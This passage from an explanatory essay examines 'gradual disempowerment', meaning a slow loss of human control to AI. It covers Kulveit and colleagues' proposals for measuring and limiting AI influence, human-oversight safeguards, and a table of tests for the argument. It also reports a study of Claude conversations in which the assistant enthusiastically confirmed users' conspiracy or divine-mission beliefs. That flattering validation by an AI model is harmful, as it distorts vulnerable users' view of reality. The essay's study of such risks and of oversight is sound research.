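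Parliament also needs the monarch's consent before it can pass a bill that affects the Crown's powers or private interests. This consent is separate from royal assent and comes earlier, while ministers can still change the bill. In 2021 the Guardian reported that more than 1,000 laws had gone through this procedure during Elizabeth II's reign. Government papers from 1973 showed that the Queen's private lawyer had pressed ministers to alter a draft law on company ownership that could have revealed her shareholdings, and the government added an exemption. Buckingham Palace said that the monarch's role was purely formal and that she always gave consent when the government asked for it.

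The reporting suggests that the Queen had some influence over matters that touched her directly, even though the formal record contained only approvals. It doesn't prove that the consent procedure caused the change, since a wealthy person's lawyer can lobby ministers without it. Assent and consent both look like ceremonies from outside, and private letters were needed to show the difference. Anyone studying a future parliament that passed every law its AI systems drafted would also need the earlier drafts, to see whether the systems had changed them because of what members wanted.

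### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response: measuring how much influence people have, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and working out how to keep a whole society aligned.

The proposed measures include AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. These are worth collecting because they could show how fast AI is taking over the work. But most of them measure who performs a task rather than who controls the result, a weakness they share with Anthropic's figures for research led by Claude. Legislative complexity is a particularly loose indicator, because legislators wrote incomprehensible tax law long before AI, and a government could write simple laws and still ignore its citizens.

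The list also includes whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, which comes closest to the counterfactual test and is the hardest item to measure. Researchers could track whether policy changes after public opinion shifts or an election replaces the government. Suppose that when support for a policy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance that the government adopts it within four years rises by 15 percentage points. If the same change in support later raised the chance by only 2 points, voters would have lost influence even if turnout had not fallen. This measure is also flawed, because opinion and policy can move together when the same AI-written news influences both voters and ministers. A strong correlation would then not show that voters control policy.

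Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI's influence through compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, and higher taxes on the income AI generates. They call such measures mostly stopgaps, because companies have a reason to get around any limit that costs them money, and countries without limits may grow richer. Compulsory oversight also needs evidence that it works, as Green argued about government algorithms. Without that evidence, it could add to the empty procedures that the argument predicts.

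The proposals for strengthening people's influence include faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and a requirement that AI's output in law and science be understandable to people. That requirement would directly address the problem of a board that cannot follow what it oversees. It could also mean giving up the best solutions if they turn out to be hard to explain.

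Sahoo (2026), in the short paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, goes further and recommends protecting budgets for long-term planning and requiring people to deliberate on some major decisions themselves, so that they keep the ability to do so. Sahoo also claims that with standard safeguards, an irreversible loss of human capacity would come after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. Those figures come from Sahoo's own simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they are not evidence about any real government. Bainbridge's work on plant operators gives stronger support for keeping people in practice.

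Kulveit and colleagues mostly call for research on the fourth response, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026 two of the paper's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, joined two Anthropic researchers in publishing *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in everyday AI use. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

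A person's true values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. A language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated that potential in the rest from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. In other cases, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

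The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in ways that seemed to go against their values. Some users said that a message they had sent did not sound like them. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so, and most of those who adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended.

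The stronger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could rate every severe case as moderate and still be within one level. The figures also cover just one company's product and come partly from that company.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software development. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, the rate seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed.

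None of this measures humanity's influence over its institutions. Under the study's definition, a prisoner can be fully empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values within it, while a company director with false beliefs about her marriage can be disempowered even though she can still close a factory. The number of disempowering conversations in a society therefore doesn't show whether it ignores its citizens or remains a working democracy. The study also counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. In the societal argument, lost skills matter because they make people easier to replace.

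Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. They offer this as a possibility, and their data do not test it.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of positive ratings than average. This finding bears more directly on the argument because the second premise relies on forms of explicit control such as consumer choice, which works only if people reject what harms them. These ratings would have encouraged the company to provide more of what harms users, much as Davidson imagined when he tried to strengthen the case. However, the result covers only users who chose to leave a rating, and a company can decide not to train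 on such ratings.

### What would count for and against

The early stages of gradual disempowerment would be hard to distinguish from successful automation, because both could bring growth, better services and regular elections. The difference is that under successful automation, people could still get what they wanted when the systems would not otherwise deliver it.

| Test | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
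|---|---|---|
| Governments that come to rely on AI for revenue | They respond less to public opinion than similar governments that still tax wages | They remain equally responsive for many years |
| People who lose their economic value | Their legal rights and public services weaken after their wages do | Their rights and services hold up or improve |
| Owners who ask a company to earn less for a human benefit | Managers or competitors make the instruction ineffective | The company changes course and survives |
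| A public decision to take back work from AI | Officials cannot carry it out, or competition soon reverses it | People resume the work and the change lasts |
| Leaders of the most automated states and companies | They lose control along with everyone else | They keep control, so power has become concentrated in a few people |

The last row would settle part of the dispute with Davidson, but it would offer little reassurance to anyone outside that group. The first row needs the most care, because countries that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Comparing the same countries before and after adoption would help, particularly if some adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their politics.

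These tests have hardly begun to apply. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, and no government yet gets most of its revenue from AI profits. Present-day evidence can show that people delegate readily and that competition discourages them from checking, but not yet what a state does once it no longer needs its citizens.

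Governments could start on the fourth test now, while a failure would still do little harm. A benefits office could process a random tenth of its claims without AI for one month each year, and publish how long the work took and how many decisions were wrong. If the staff managed it, the office could still take the work back from AI. If they did worse each year, the public would know that the office was losing this ability before everyone who could train new staff had left.
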